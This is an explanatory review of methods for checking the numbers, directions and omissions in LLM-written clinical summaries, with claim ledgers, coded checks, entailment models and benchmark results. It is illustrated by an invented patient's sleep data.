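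The drop occurred because BMI had defined the groups, with 30 or above as obese and below 25 as normal weight. Once the analysis accounts for each person's exact BMI, the group label explains very little more. The data therefore give almost no evidence of a group effect separate from a gradual association with BMI, but this doesn't show that the 10,041 differences were false or that obesity is unrelated to brain activity. Fan and colleagues call the example a stress test, not a biological finding. In a second, public dataset, the same adjustment reduced 550 differences to none.

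A report could quote 10,041 correctly and still mislead, for example by describing 10,041 independent effects of obesity. The claim builder therefore put both counts, 10,041 and eight, into one claim, with the 99.9% drop and the direction "absorbed after BMI adjustment". The auditor flagged the circular use of BMI. The controller then limited the claim to cautious wording and banned the phrases "independent obesity effect" and "obesity-specific mechanism". Code prints this claim as a unit, so the two counts always appear together. With a hybrid template, the model could fill in the blank with 10,041 and leave out the eight.

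### A ledger entry for the drop in sleep

The invented patient's average sleep needs similar treatment, because it depends partly on one doubtful night. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | sleep_change_01, comparison |
| Standard text | Average recorded sleep was 7.3 hours on the six nights before the visit and 5.8 hours on the six nights after it (6.2 hours without night 12). |
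| Source | Comparison of nights 1–6 with nights 7–12, and outlier check on night 12 |
| Numbers | 7.3, 5.8 and 6.2 hours; six nights in each period |
| Direction | Decrease between the two periods |
| Risk tags | Few readings; neighbouring nights may be related; possible sensor fault on night 12 |
| Allowed strength | Cautious |
| Permitted wording | "averaged", "the watch recorded", "lower after the visit than before it" |
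| Forbidden phrases | "steadily worsening", "declining every night", "driving her low mood", "because of poor sleep", "insomnia", "urgent" |

The renderer would print the standard text, and the model might add, "It may be worth checking whether the watch recorded all of night 12." The ledger would have no entry for the cause of her low mood.

The model could still write, "Her low mood comes after a run of short nights." That sentence avoids every forbidden phrase but implies the same cause. A longer list would catch a few more versions, but not all of them. On a card of fewer than 15 words, the safest choice is to print a shorter form of the standard text without the connecting prose.

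The finding that sleep showed no trend after the visit needs its own entry. Fan and colleagues tested trial reports only for increases and decreases, and they note that a null result would need a neutral state in the ledger and wording that doesn't imply an effect.

### Tests on brain-imaging reports

Fan and colleagues compared claim-locked reporting with six other methods, giving all seven the same evidence. Each method wrote 20 reports, five for each combination of two brain datasets and two models (Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The team defined *reproducibility* as the count of numbers that the runs shared divided by the count of all numbers that appeared in any of them. They also counted sentences that had a strong word, such as "robust" or "causal", but no hedge, such as "may".

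| Method | Reproducibility of numbers | Overstated sentences per report |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing from the evidence | 32.3% | 2.95 |
| Instructions to be faithful | 26.0% | 1.95 |
| Required output structure | 22.0% | 1.85 |
| Citations to labelled evidence | 24.1% | 1.50 |
| Second pass to correct the draft | 15.2% | 2.75 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0.75 |

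Instructions, structure and citations reduced overstatement but did not improve reproducibility, because the model still chose which numbers to report. The 98.5% for claim-locked reporting follows almost entirely from its design, since code prints the numbers from the same ledger every time. Its lead of 37.4 points over the hybrid template is more informative, because code prints the numbers in both. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few reports, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 60 points.

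The team also tested partial versions of the method. When the model received the prepared claims but wrote the numbers itself, reproducibility was 85.0%. Printing the numbers with code raised it to 98.0%. The auditor and controller barely changed reproducibility but reduced overstated sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

A word count can miss overstatements phrased in unusual words, so four members of the research team read matched excerpts without knowing which method had produced them. They found an average of 0.60 overstatements per report for claim-locked reporting, 1.85 for the hybrid template and 2.55 for free writing. For unsupported content, the averages were 0.53, 2.33 and 1.65, in the same order. Claim-locked reporting still produced about one piece of unsupported content for every two reports, presumably in the connecting prose.

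### Tests on clinical trial reports

The second set of tests used 200 clinical trial results from a public dataset, in which annotators had marked whether a treatment significantly increased or decreased an outcome. Two runs with each of the two models gave 800 short reports per method. Reproducibility was 100% for claim-locked reporting, 90.0% for a required output structure, and 79.5% for the hybrid template. The required structure did better than the hybrid template here, probably because short reports contain few numbers to choose from.

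A reviewer who didn't know which method had produced each report then checked the direction of the effect in 120 reports per method, covering 30 trials. Claim-locked reporting reversed none of the 116 directions that the reviewer could determine. The other methods reversed 5.6% to 14.3%, with the hybrid template reversing the most. Zero errors in 116 independent reports would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, but reports on the same trial are not independent, so the true rate could be higher.

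This test favours claim-locked reporting. Annotators had already determined each trial's direction, and code copied it into the ledger and printed it, whereas the other methods relied on a model to state the direction correctly in its own sentences. The test therefore shows that claim-locking can preserve a known direction, but not whether it can determine one. The test is reasonable for a pipeline like MIND, where rules compute the direction, as long as the rules are right. For the patient whose daily steps "decreased from 5,450 to 6,350", claim-locking would preserve the contradiction.

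An automatic check for numbers with no match in the evidence raised fewer flags per report for the hybrid template (0.11) than for claim-locked reporting (0.23), but the hybrid template's flags included more serious errors. The team inspected the flags by hand. Of the 181 for claim-locked reporting, one was a parsing error and the other 180 were harmless mismatches, such as details from outside the evidence excerpt. Of the 89 for the hybrid template, 20 were invented statistical results, which appeared in 2.5% of its reports. Free writing produced 47 invented results, in 5.9% of its reports.

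Manual inspection makes the comparison much more meaningful, but it covered only numbers that the check had flagged. The check accepts any number within 5% of a value in the evidence, so it would not flag "6.0 hours" when the recorded value is 5.8. Automatic faithfulness scores did not settle the comparison, because claim-locked reporting ranked first on one and last on another.

### Reproducible errors

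A system that wrote "5.3 hours" on every run would score 100% for reproducibility even though the figure is wrong. Claim-locked reporting controls how a report presents its evidence but doesn't correct errors in it. A false 4.1-hour reading would go into the ledger unchanged, and so would the falling trend that appears when the rules are applied to all twelve nights together. The auditor could stop either error only if its developers had already listed that error.

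The ledger can also include a model's judgements. In the brain-imaging reports, a language model helped to label how well the scientific literature supported certain claims, and each label set the initial limit on how strongly a report could word the claim. Fan and colleagues froze the labels before any writing began, so a mistaken label would have affected every report. They suggest that experts replace or check these labels.

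### What the restrictions cost

Systems that limit what the model may write are practical to run. With DeepSeek as the writer, claim-locked reporting took a median of 77 seconds per brain-imaging report and produced about 4,200 tokens. Free writing took 112 seconds and 5,400 tokens, and adding a correction pass took 295 seconds and 16,700 tokens. The sleep system's savings are less clear. Cheng and colleagues describe it as cheaper than both single-prompt methods they tested, but their full results show that the prompt with examples cost slightly less for all six models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that prompt cost 1.9 cents per night and the sleep system cost 2.2 cents.

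Development takes more work because each field of medicine needs its own types of claim, list of recognised terms, risk tags and audit rules. For sleep, someone has to decide how many nights of data justify the word "fell" and which phrases amount to a diagnosis. Little of this would carry over to blood tests or wound care.

Language models could do some of this work in advance. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), a group of models wrote and tested a Python program that turns simple facts into sentences. The finished program, about 168 lines long on average, runs without a language model. Six language-processing experts checked 100 of its outputs and found no hallucinations, while Llama 3.3 70B, writing directly from the same facts, had major ones in 5% of its outputs. Both left out information in 6% of outputs. Two software engineers could usually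 fix an omission within five minutes by editing the code. The facts were encyclopaedic, such as a composer's birthplace, so a clinical version would be harder to build and would need clinicians to review its rules.

Fixed sentences may also read less naturally. The experts found awkward or ungrammatical language in 19% of the program's outputs and 22% of Llama's, but a language model judge rated the program's grammar lower, especially on facts with swapped names. Longer clinical narratives also need to connect related events. BT-45's readers struggled partly because its sentences did not do this, and a renderer that prints one claim at a time could easily have the same problem.

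### The case for leaving the model more freedom

A ledger can contain only the kinds of claim that its developers anticipated. Suppose the invented patient's last note mentions that she was about to start night shifts. A rule that analyses sleep durations would not connect the shifts to her sleep, but a model that reads the note could. A narrative could be faithful to the ledger and still omit this connection, which her psychiatrist would want to know about. Tight restrictions can therefore replace unsupported claims with omissions, which were already the more common type of major error in the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues examined.

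Developers can also restrict which facts the model may use and leave the interpretation to the model. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) does this for reports on COVID-19 projections. The system allows only fair comparisons, such as between two scenarios that differ only in vaccination policy. An algorithm then picks out surprising values, such as a state whose projection is far from what the overall totals would suggest. The model describes the patterns, chooses the two or three that matter most for policy, explains why they matter and writes the summary. Because the model still produces the explanations itself, it can invent a reason for a number that the system computed.

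For a clinical dashboard, a sensible compromise would be to prevent the model from changing the findings but let it add questions in a separate, clearly labelled section. For example, "Did her night shifts begin around the time she started sleeping less?" uses the note and the finding without claiming that one explains the other. The question could still steer the psychiatrist towards one explanation, but the psychiatrist can check it with the patient.

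## Checking numbers, directions and omissions with code

A model that writes only connecting prose can still state a wrong trend, so the finished text needs checking before a clinician sees it. Ordinary code can do much of this checking because the findings already contain the correct numbers and directions.

### Matching claims to findings

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Split the narrative into claims.
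2. Extract the entity (the thing measured), value, unit, period and direction from each claim.
3. Match each claim to a finding of the same type, about the same entity and period.
4. Compare the directions, and compare the values using a tolerance that suits the quantity.
5. Pass the claim if everything agrees, reject it if anything conflicts, and mark it as uncheckable if no finding covers it.

For "Sleep is steadily worsening, averaging 5.8 hours, and is driving her low mood", the steps give these results:

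| Claim | Extracted parts | Matching finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep is steadily worsening | Total sleep, no value, nights 7–12 (assumed), falling trend | No trend from night 7 to night 12 | Reject |
| Sleep averages 5.8 hours | Total sleep, 5.8, hours, nights 7–12 (assumed) | Average of 5.8 hours on nights 7–12 | Pass |
| Her mood is low | Mood, low | None, unless she filled in a questionnaire | Uncheckable |
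| Poor sleep is driving her low mood | Sleep and mood, cause | None | Uncheckable |

The correct result for the trend depends on step 3. "Worsening" and the drop from 7.3 to 5.8 hours both point downwards, so a program that compared only directions would pass the claim. The program also needs a list of phrases for each type of finding, with "steadily worsening" under trends and "lower than before" under comparisons. The list has to differ between measures, because "worsening" means a fall in hours of sleep but a rise in a depression score.

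The sentence doesn't give a period either. If the program used all twelve nights by default, it would find the falling trend that the rules report for that period and pass the claim. It is safer to require the model to give dates for every trend, and to reject any trend without them.

More code would not settle the causal claim, because none of the findings is about causes. The program should therefore not count "uncheckable" as a pass. It can remove such claims from a short card. In longer text, it can send them to an entailment model, a language model judge or a person.

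### Rounding and derived numbers

Solatorio defines four ways for a number to match a stored value. The two can be exactly equal, equal after rounding to the same number of decimal places, or equal after a change of scale, such as from thousands to units. They can also differ by a set margin, but only if the text includes a qualifier such as "about". The choice depends on the quantity. Drug doses, for example, may need exact equality. The invented patient's average after the visit is 5.8167 hours, so "5.8 hours" matches after rounding to one decimal place, but "5.9 hours" does not.

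Researchers often use percentage margins to score models. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025), a test of written descriptions of time series, accepts a mean, minimum or maximum within 5% of the true value. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) accepts errors of 5% in counts and percentages, two percentage points in differences between percentages, and 10% in odds ratios. These margins are reasonable for comparing models but too loose for approving a clinical sentence. Five percent of 37.0°C is 1.85 degrees, so a normal temperature of 37.0°C could be reported as a fever of 38.8°C and still pass.

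Some correct numbers don't appear in any finding because the model calculated them. To check "she sleeps 20% less than before", the program has to calculate the percentage itself, preferably from unrounded averages. The fall from 7.3 to 5.8167 hours is 20.3%, which rounds to 20%. Using the printed averages, 7.3 and 5.8, gives 20.5%, which rounds to 21%, so the program would reject a correct sentence.

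The program should also limit which calculations it tries. Suppose the model wrongly writes that her sleep fell by 1.1 hours. If the program can subtract any night's sleep from any other's, it will find that night 5 was 1.1 hours longer than night 9 and accept the claim. Letting it compare only the two averages in the matching finding prevents this.

### Negation and paraphrase

A program that searches for forbidden phrases such as "decline steadily" would reject the true sentence "Her sleep did not decline steadily but dropped once." Reversing the meaning whenever "not" appears doesn't work either, because "her sleep not only fell but kept falling" asserts a decline.

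*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for hospital summaries. It converts both the summary and the patient's record into claims with an entity, attribute, value and time. It pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar one in the record, using the similarity score only for this matching. Coded rules then check whether the two claims agree.

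The negation rule looks for cues such as "no", "denies" and "ruled out". It rejects "antibiotics were not prescribed" if the record mentions three days of intravenous antibiotics. Other rules compare values, units and the order of events, and check for states that can't occur together, such as being intubated and breathing room air unaided.

The checker accepted 2,628 of 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, but 288 of the accepted claims were unsupported. It caught 69.5% of all unsupported claims. The published rates imply that it also rejected about 500 supported claims, so more than 40% of its rejections were false alarms. Clinicians had reviewed the extracted claims before the rules ran, so the checker would probably do worse without them.

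Other results in the study are hard to reconcile. Two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records, yet the error counts imply about nine unsupported claims per summary. Zeba and colleagues also report that removing any one rule made the checker accept fewer supported claims. But a claim has to pass every rule, so removing one should not reduce the number accepted.

Paraphrase is difficult for coded checks to handle, even in a narrow subject. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) compares checkers on short restaurant descriptions. A script using regular expressions (patterns for matching text) was 99.5% accurate on computer-generated descriptions but only 82% accurate on human-written ones, which varied much more. A keyword matcher's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 68.5%. Current language models probably vary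 their wording more than the older generator did, so a team that relies on coded patterns should also restrict the model's vocabulary, for example with the permitted wording in a claim ledger.

### Extracting the values with a language model

A language model can read values from paraphrases that a coded pattern misses. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, used one to extract values from reports generated from 1,190 patient records, each with 11 attributes, such as age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and type of chest pain. A model wrote a short clinical report from each record, compared the two, and corrected any missing or contradictory values in the report. It then extracted the values from the corrected text, and code compared them with the originals. Categories had to match exactly and numbers had to be within 0.5.

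On average, 94.61% of the values in a record matched. All 11 values matched in 539 records, and at least 90% matched in 1,135. These figures are consistent with 596 records having one mismatch and 55 having two, for a total of 706 mismatches among 13,090 values. More than half of the reports therefore had at least one mismatch, even after the correction step. The appendicitis notes had a similar pattern: a small share of the values were wrong, but most notes had at least one error.

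Some mismatches may be the extractor's mistakes rather than the writer's, and Maliha and Kabir didn't test the extractor separately. An extractor can also hide errors by misreading a wrong value as the right one. *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark of patient safety reports, guards against this by giving its extractor the narrative and the meaning of each field but never the original values, so it can't copy the expected answers.

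The 0.5 tolerance is strict for cholesterol, which is often above 200 mg/dL, but loose for ST depression, a downward shift in part of the heart's electrical trace. Cardiologists commonly treat 1 mm of depression during exercise as abnormal. A report that changed 0.6 mm to 1.0 mm would move the reading into the abnormal range and still count as a match. For the invented patient, the same tolerance would accept 6.2 hours as her average after the visit, although that figure leaves out the short night.

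A text can also match the original values without being faithful. The published example describes a woman with "chest pain classified as type 4, indicative of typical angina", but type 4 in this dataset means the patient has no symptoms. An extractor that picked up the "4" would score the field as correct. The example also comments on the woman's cardiovascular risk, although the prompt included an instruction not to add medical assumptions. Such additions don't affect the score because it covers only the 11 original values.

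### PROVE and planted errors

*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system for checking the tables and listings in clinical trial reports. The language model has a smaller role here, which is to match differently worded labels to familiar quantities. Coded rules then do the arithmetic and decide whether there is an error. One rule recalculates each percentage from its count and denominator, and another checks that no subgroup has a larger count than the group that contains it.

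The team created ten artificial sets of reports for a lung cancer trial, each with a clean copy and a copy containing 15 planted errors. When the labels matched the wording in the rules exactly, every automated version of PROVE found all the errors and raised no false alarms. The team then reworded some of the labels and compared ways of matching them.

| Method | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were real |
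|---|---|---|
| Exact label match | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Similar spelling | 58.8% | 98.8% |
| Similar meaning, from a small text-embedding model | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Language model matches the labels | 99.3% | 100% |
| Manual review | 46.7% | 52.6% |

All four automated versions used the same numerical rules, so the missed errors probably came from labels that the software failed to recognise. This is good evidence for using a language model to match the wording and code to make the decision. The manual result is a weaker comparison because seven biostatisticians reviewed one set each, for between 15 minutes and an hour, and a full quality check would take much longer.

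Lu and colleagues planted only kinds of error that the rules can detect, so the 99.3% applies only to those kinds. They call this "within-library" recall. If the rules covered 60% of the errors in real reports, the same detection rate would find about 60% of all errors. Real errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones. For instance, a check that the tables agree would miss an incorrect patient count copied into every table.

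The invented patient's narrative has the same problem. A team could plant 100 wrong averages in it, catch them all and still have no way to detect the phrase "driving her low mood". The team could estimate how many errors a checker misses in practice only after clinicians had marked the errors in a sample of real narratives.

### After a failed check

When a claim fails a check, the program can send the model the finding it contradicts and ask for a rewrite. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated rewriting on notes from 250 artificial consultations. With GPT-4.1, 74.8% of notes passed the checks on the first draft and 98.4% passed within three rounds. For a small model that ran on a single consumer computer, the share rose from 26.8% to 75.2%. If a note still failed, the system discarded it or gave the consultation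 to the larger model.

Each rewrite changes only the sections with a reported problem. When the small model revised the whole note, it damaged sound sections, for example by copying the treatment plan into the assessment. Telling it to preserve those sections didn't prevent this, so code now keeps them unchanged.

The higher pass rates don't prove that the notes became correct, because the checkers were language model judges. Repeated attempts also give a wrong claim more chances to pass. Zeba and colleagues' checker missed about 30% of unsupported claims. If a model kept rephrasing the same unsupported claim and each version had that chance of passing, one would pass within three attempts about two thirds of the time.

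A limit on retries reduces this risk. A system by Dehkalani and colleagues answers questions about the records of 532 newborns with suspected brain injury from a lack of oxygen. It allows one repair, for which the checking model must send back an instruction, not a replacement number. The system then queries the database again and repeats every check. If the second answer fails, or if the checker is unavailable, the system gives no answer.

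The team hasn't yet tested the checking and refusal stages. Without them, the system answered correctly 66.4% of the time when asked 25 questions five times each, so those stages would have many errors to catch.

When a narrative is based on findings, code can print the template sentence after one failed rewrite instead of showing nothing. The patient's card would then read "The average total sleep decreased from 7.3 hours (nights 1–6) to 5.8 hours (nights 7–12)." This is clumsier than a model's prose, but it can't contain an invented cause. The system should withhold the text only when the finding is unreliable, for example because the watch recorded too few nights. It should then tell the clinician that the summary is missing, since an empty space could look like "no change".

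### Searching for omissions

A program that only checks the narrative's claims can't detect a finding that the narrative leaves out. To find omissions, a program has to go through the findings and look for a claim that reports each one. Checking for omissions matters at least as much in practice as checking claims. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts.

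Some older tests counted both kinds of error in one figure. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes the *slot error rate*, where a slot is a piece of information that the text should contain:

slot error rate = (missing + added + wrong + repeated values) / number of slots

Missing information was the most common problem in that study. The combined rate is convenient for ranking systems, but a team that wants to fix a system needs to see omissions separately. Two simple measures do this:

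recall = required findings that the narrative reports / all required findings

coverage = types of measurement that the narrative mentions / types of measurement with data

Suppose a narrative about the invented patient has to report two findings, the drop in average sleep and the 4.1-hour night. The faulty sentence gives only the later average and doesn't mention the short night, so a strict matcher would give it a recall of 0 out of 2. Its coverage would still be 100%, because it mentions sleep, the only measurement.

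### The dementia monitoring benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test daily summaries of people living with dementia. The data came from TIHM-1.5, a public dataset covering 56 people over 2,803 patient-days. It includes heart rate, blood pressure, body temperature, movement around the home and sleep. The team set aside 100 patient-days for the test.

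Fixed rules determined which events a summary should report. A reading was abnormal if it fell outside these ranges:

- heart rate: 50–90 beats per minute
- systolic blood pressure: 90–140 mmHg
- diastolic blood pressure: 60–90 mmHg
- temperature: 35.0–37.5°C

The rules also recorded a duration event if readings stayed out of range for at least 30 minutes. A summary received credit for an abnormality only if it named the vital sign and explicitly called it abnormal, as in "high blood pressure".

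The models received the data in one of three forms: raw readings as text, computed statistics, or charts with the thresholds marked. The statistics included the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each measurement, and came with flags for abnormal values.

The table also shows three conventional scores. SummaC and AlignScore estimate whether a source text supports a summary, and GPT-4o-mini rated clarity from 1 to 5.

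| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | Coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw readings | Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 0% | 41.4% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw readings | Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw readings | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
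| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Charts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

Computed statistics helped all four text models, which supports doing the analysis in code. But a model given the right findings may still not report them. Even the best of the four, Gemma-3-27B, left out 63% of the abnormalities, although its input flagged abnormal values.

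The near-zero recall from raw readings is partly due to the prompts. The prompt for raw data asked for trends, spikes and dips but didn't include normal ranges, which the other two prompts did. A summary containing "systolic pressure peaked at 177" without describing the reading as abnormal would have received no credit.

The charts' lead is even harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than the Llama and Gemma models, and Shukla and colleagues didn't test any model on both charts and text. The chart prompt also specified the exact wording the matcher searched for, such as "Heart Rate was Abnormally High". Each chart showed one vital sign, which the prompt required the model to name, so full coverage was almost guaranteed. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that charts are a better input than statistics.

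The perfect duration recall is probably based on very few events. All the duration scores are multiples of 20%, which is consistent with as few as five events in the whole test.

### Why the conventional scores disagreed

Llama-3-8B scored 4.00 for clarity with both raw readings and statistics, although its abnormality recall was 0% with one and 33.3% with the other. The chart summaries had the highest recall but the lowest AlignScore and the second-lowest SummaC score. A team that chose its system by clarity, AlignScore and SummaC could pick one that reports no abnormalities.

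The disagreement partly reflects what each score measures. SummaC and AlignScore measure whether the source supports the statements in the summary, so a short summary that omits every abnormality can still score well. A clear sentence can also be wrong, as when a summary said that blood pressure had stayed within normal limits on a day when the patient's systolic pressure was 177 mmHg. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the chart summaries, because both scores used a table of data as the source text, while Gemini had worked from images.

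Recall can also miss errors. On another day, a patient's systolic pressure reached 188 mmHg at 14:36 and stayed high in readings until 17:55. The summary reported an abnormally high peak of 150 mmHg between 13:00 and 13:30. The matcher would count this as correct, despite the wrong value and time, because the summary named the right vital sign and called it abnormal. A system could also reach 100% recall by calling every reading abnormal. Shukla and colleagues flagged abnormalities that matched no event as hallucinations, but don't report how many they found.

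A release check therefore needs both a search for omissions, which tests whether the narrative mentions each event, and a claim check, which tests whether the stated values, times and directions are right.

### Which findings must appear

A program can calculate recall only if it has a list of required findings. Asking a language model whether anything is missing is a poor substitute. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with 500 pairs of consultation notes. Each pair had a correct note and a copy with one error, which in 298 pairs was a missing fact. Eight designs of language model judge scored the faulty copy lower in 79–94% of pairs when it had added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was missing a fact, where guessing would give 50%.

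Rewording the prompt and asking the judge several times didn't produce a usable detector. The system did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. An open question about missing content gives a model no text to examine, so it helps to ask about a specific fact, such as whether the note mentions the penicillin allergy.

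Omissions are easier to check in a rule-based pipeline, because the rules have already produced a list of findings. It is harder to choose which of them the reader needs. With seventeen measures, a summary that had to include every finding would fill the dashboard and take up the time it was meant to save the clinician.

Choosing which findings a narrative must include requires written criteria. When two language models graded the importance of the same facts without a rubric, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.66 with a written rubric, though for a different pair of models and a larger set of facts.

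Past summaries are another source of criteria. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in the summary. Their system flags a possible omission when a new summary doesn't cover one of the 100 sentences most likely to be included.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance. A model trained this way will also learn the clinicians' habitual omissions. A new sensor dashboard also has no archive of summaries to train on.

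For the invented patient, a reasonable starting list of required findings would include any significant change in a measure her psychiatrist planned to review and any outlier beyond the cutoff. It would also include the "no trend" finding whenever the narrative describes a trend. Clinicians would need to revise the list as they find exceptions, like the breathing-tube size missing from BT-Nurse's summary. If a narrative omits a required finding, code can add the template sentence for that finding without asking the model to rewrite anything.

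## Checking meaning with entailment models and language model judges

Coded checks depend on lists of phrases and have no finding to compare with a phrase like "driving her low mood". Entailment models and language model judges compare a claim with the findings by meaning, so they can handle wording that nobody anticipated. They also make errors, and a development team needs to know how many before relying on them.

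### Testing each claim against the findings

The usual method splits the narrative and tests the pieces one at a time:

1. Write the findings out as plain text. MIND's template sentences already have this form.
2. Split the narrative into claims.
3. Ask an entailment model whether the findings, if true, make each claim true.
4. Calculate the share of claims that fail.

An entailment model is usually a fairly small language model that its developers trained on pairs of texts with human labels. Researchers call the first text (here the findings) the *premise* and the second (the claim) the *hypothesis*. The model labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In their study of menstrual health summaries, Ayadi and colleagues calculate the last step as follows:

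unsupported share = (1/n) × Σ (1 − sᵢ)

Here n is the number of claims, and sᵢ is 1 if the premise entails claim i and 0 otherwise. Contradicted claims and neutral claims both count as unsupported.

Suppose the premise consists of the template sentences for the invented patient's drop in average sleep, the lack of a trend after the visit and the 4.1-hour night. A perfect entailment model would label the faulty sentence like this:

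| Claim | Label | s |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep is steadily worsening | Contradiction | 0 |
| Sleep averages 5.8 hours | Entailment | 1 |
| Her mood is low | Neutral | 0 |
| Poor sleep is driving her low mood | Neutral | 0 |

The unsupported share is 3/4, or 75%. If the premise also included a high depression score, the claim about her mood would pass and the share would fall to 50%.

The causal claim would still be neutral. Findings entail a claim only if the claim must be true whenever the findings are. Here, something else, such as a bereavement, could explain every finding. More sleep readings or mood scores would not change the label. Only a source that names the cause could, such as a note in which her psychiatrist attributed the low mood to poor sleep.

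### Errors in the splitting

The unsupported share also depends on how the software divides the text. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) used four language models to split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into single facts. For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. Clinical experts reviewed the splitting of 20 notes and found only one complete list of facts. GPT-4o's facts were all correct, but 12% of them combined several pieces of information.

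A claim that the splitter drops never reaches the checker. If the splitter left out "is driving her low mood", the unsupported share of the faulty sentence would fall from 75% to 67%, and the causal claim would stay in the narrative.

Splitting a summary into claims can also create an error. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a summary that listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had not found. One of the resulting claims was that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test can't detect.

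Two measures from *FactEHR* help to locate these problems:

fact precision = facts that the note entails / all facts in the list

fact recall = sentences in the note that the list entails / all sentences in the note

On discharge summaries, GPT-4o's lists had an average precision of 97.0% but a recall of 79.0%. These problems should be smaller on a dashboard like MIND's, because a short card is easier to split than a discharge summary, which may run to thousands of words.

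### What the automatic scores measure

Several published scores use entailment or a related idea. They measure different things, although papers often report all of them as "faithfulness".

| Method | What it compares | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each small fact in the text with a trusted source | The source appears to support most of the facts |
| AlignScore | The text with a source, using a model trained on entailment, question answering and retrieval | The model estimates that the source supports the text |
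| SelfCheckGPT | The text with other texts that the same model wrote for the same task | The model gives much the same content each time |
| Language model judge | Whatever the prompt specifies | The judge considers the criteria met |
| Panel of judges | The same, with several models voting | Enough of the models agree |

SelfCheckGPT doesn't use a source, which is useful when none exists but a serious limitation when the findings are available. If a model wrote "driving her low mood" in all ten runs, the phrase would score well even if the findings didn't support it.

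Scores that use a source can still fail on statistical claims. *Provenance Before Prose*, which tested claim-locked reports, whose numbers and directions are fixed before writing, applied FActScore and SelfCheckGPT to reports on 30 clinical trials. In one trial of how the body processes a drug, a freely written report stated an increase when the correct result was a decrease. It received a FActScore of 1.00 because it reused numbers from the source. In another trial, the claim-locked report correctly stated that an outcome had risen from 2.77 to 5.76, but it received 0.00 because it expressed the direction through the two numbers and not in the source's words.

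The same errors could affect the sleep narrative. A checker could pass the false sentence "Her average sleep rose from 5.8 to 7.3 hours" because both numbers are correct, and could fail the correct sentence "She averaged 7.3 hours before the visit and 5.8 after it" because it never uses the word "decreased".

Claim-locked reports had the lowest average FActScore, at 0.552, although a reviewer found no reversed directions in them. Free writing scored 0.835 but reversed 12.0% of the directions that the reviewer could determine. Claim-locked reports ranked first on SelfCheckGPT, at 0.974.

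The study made only one judge call per report for FActScore, so a version that checks each fact separately might do better. But code can compare a direction with a finding far more reliably. A team should keep that check even if it adds other scores.

### VeriFact and its clinicians

Language model judges need to be tested against the judgments of people who know the subject. Chung and colleagues built VeriFact, which checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, splits the summary and the notes into short statements. For each summary statement, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the notes. Llama then labels the summary statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

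The test used 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from summaries written by doctors or the Llama model. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The majority label became the standard, and additional physicians settled the remaining disagreements.

| Model-written summaries | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact's best agreement with the standard | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Agreement between clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% |

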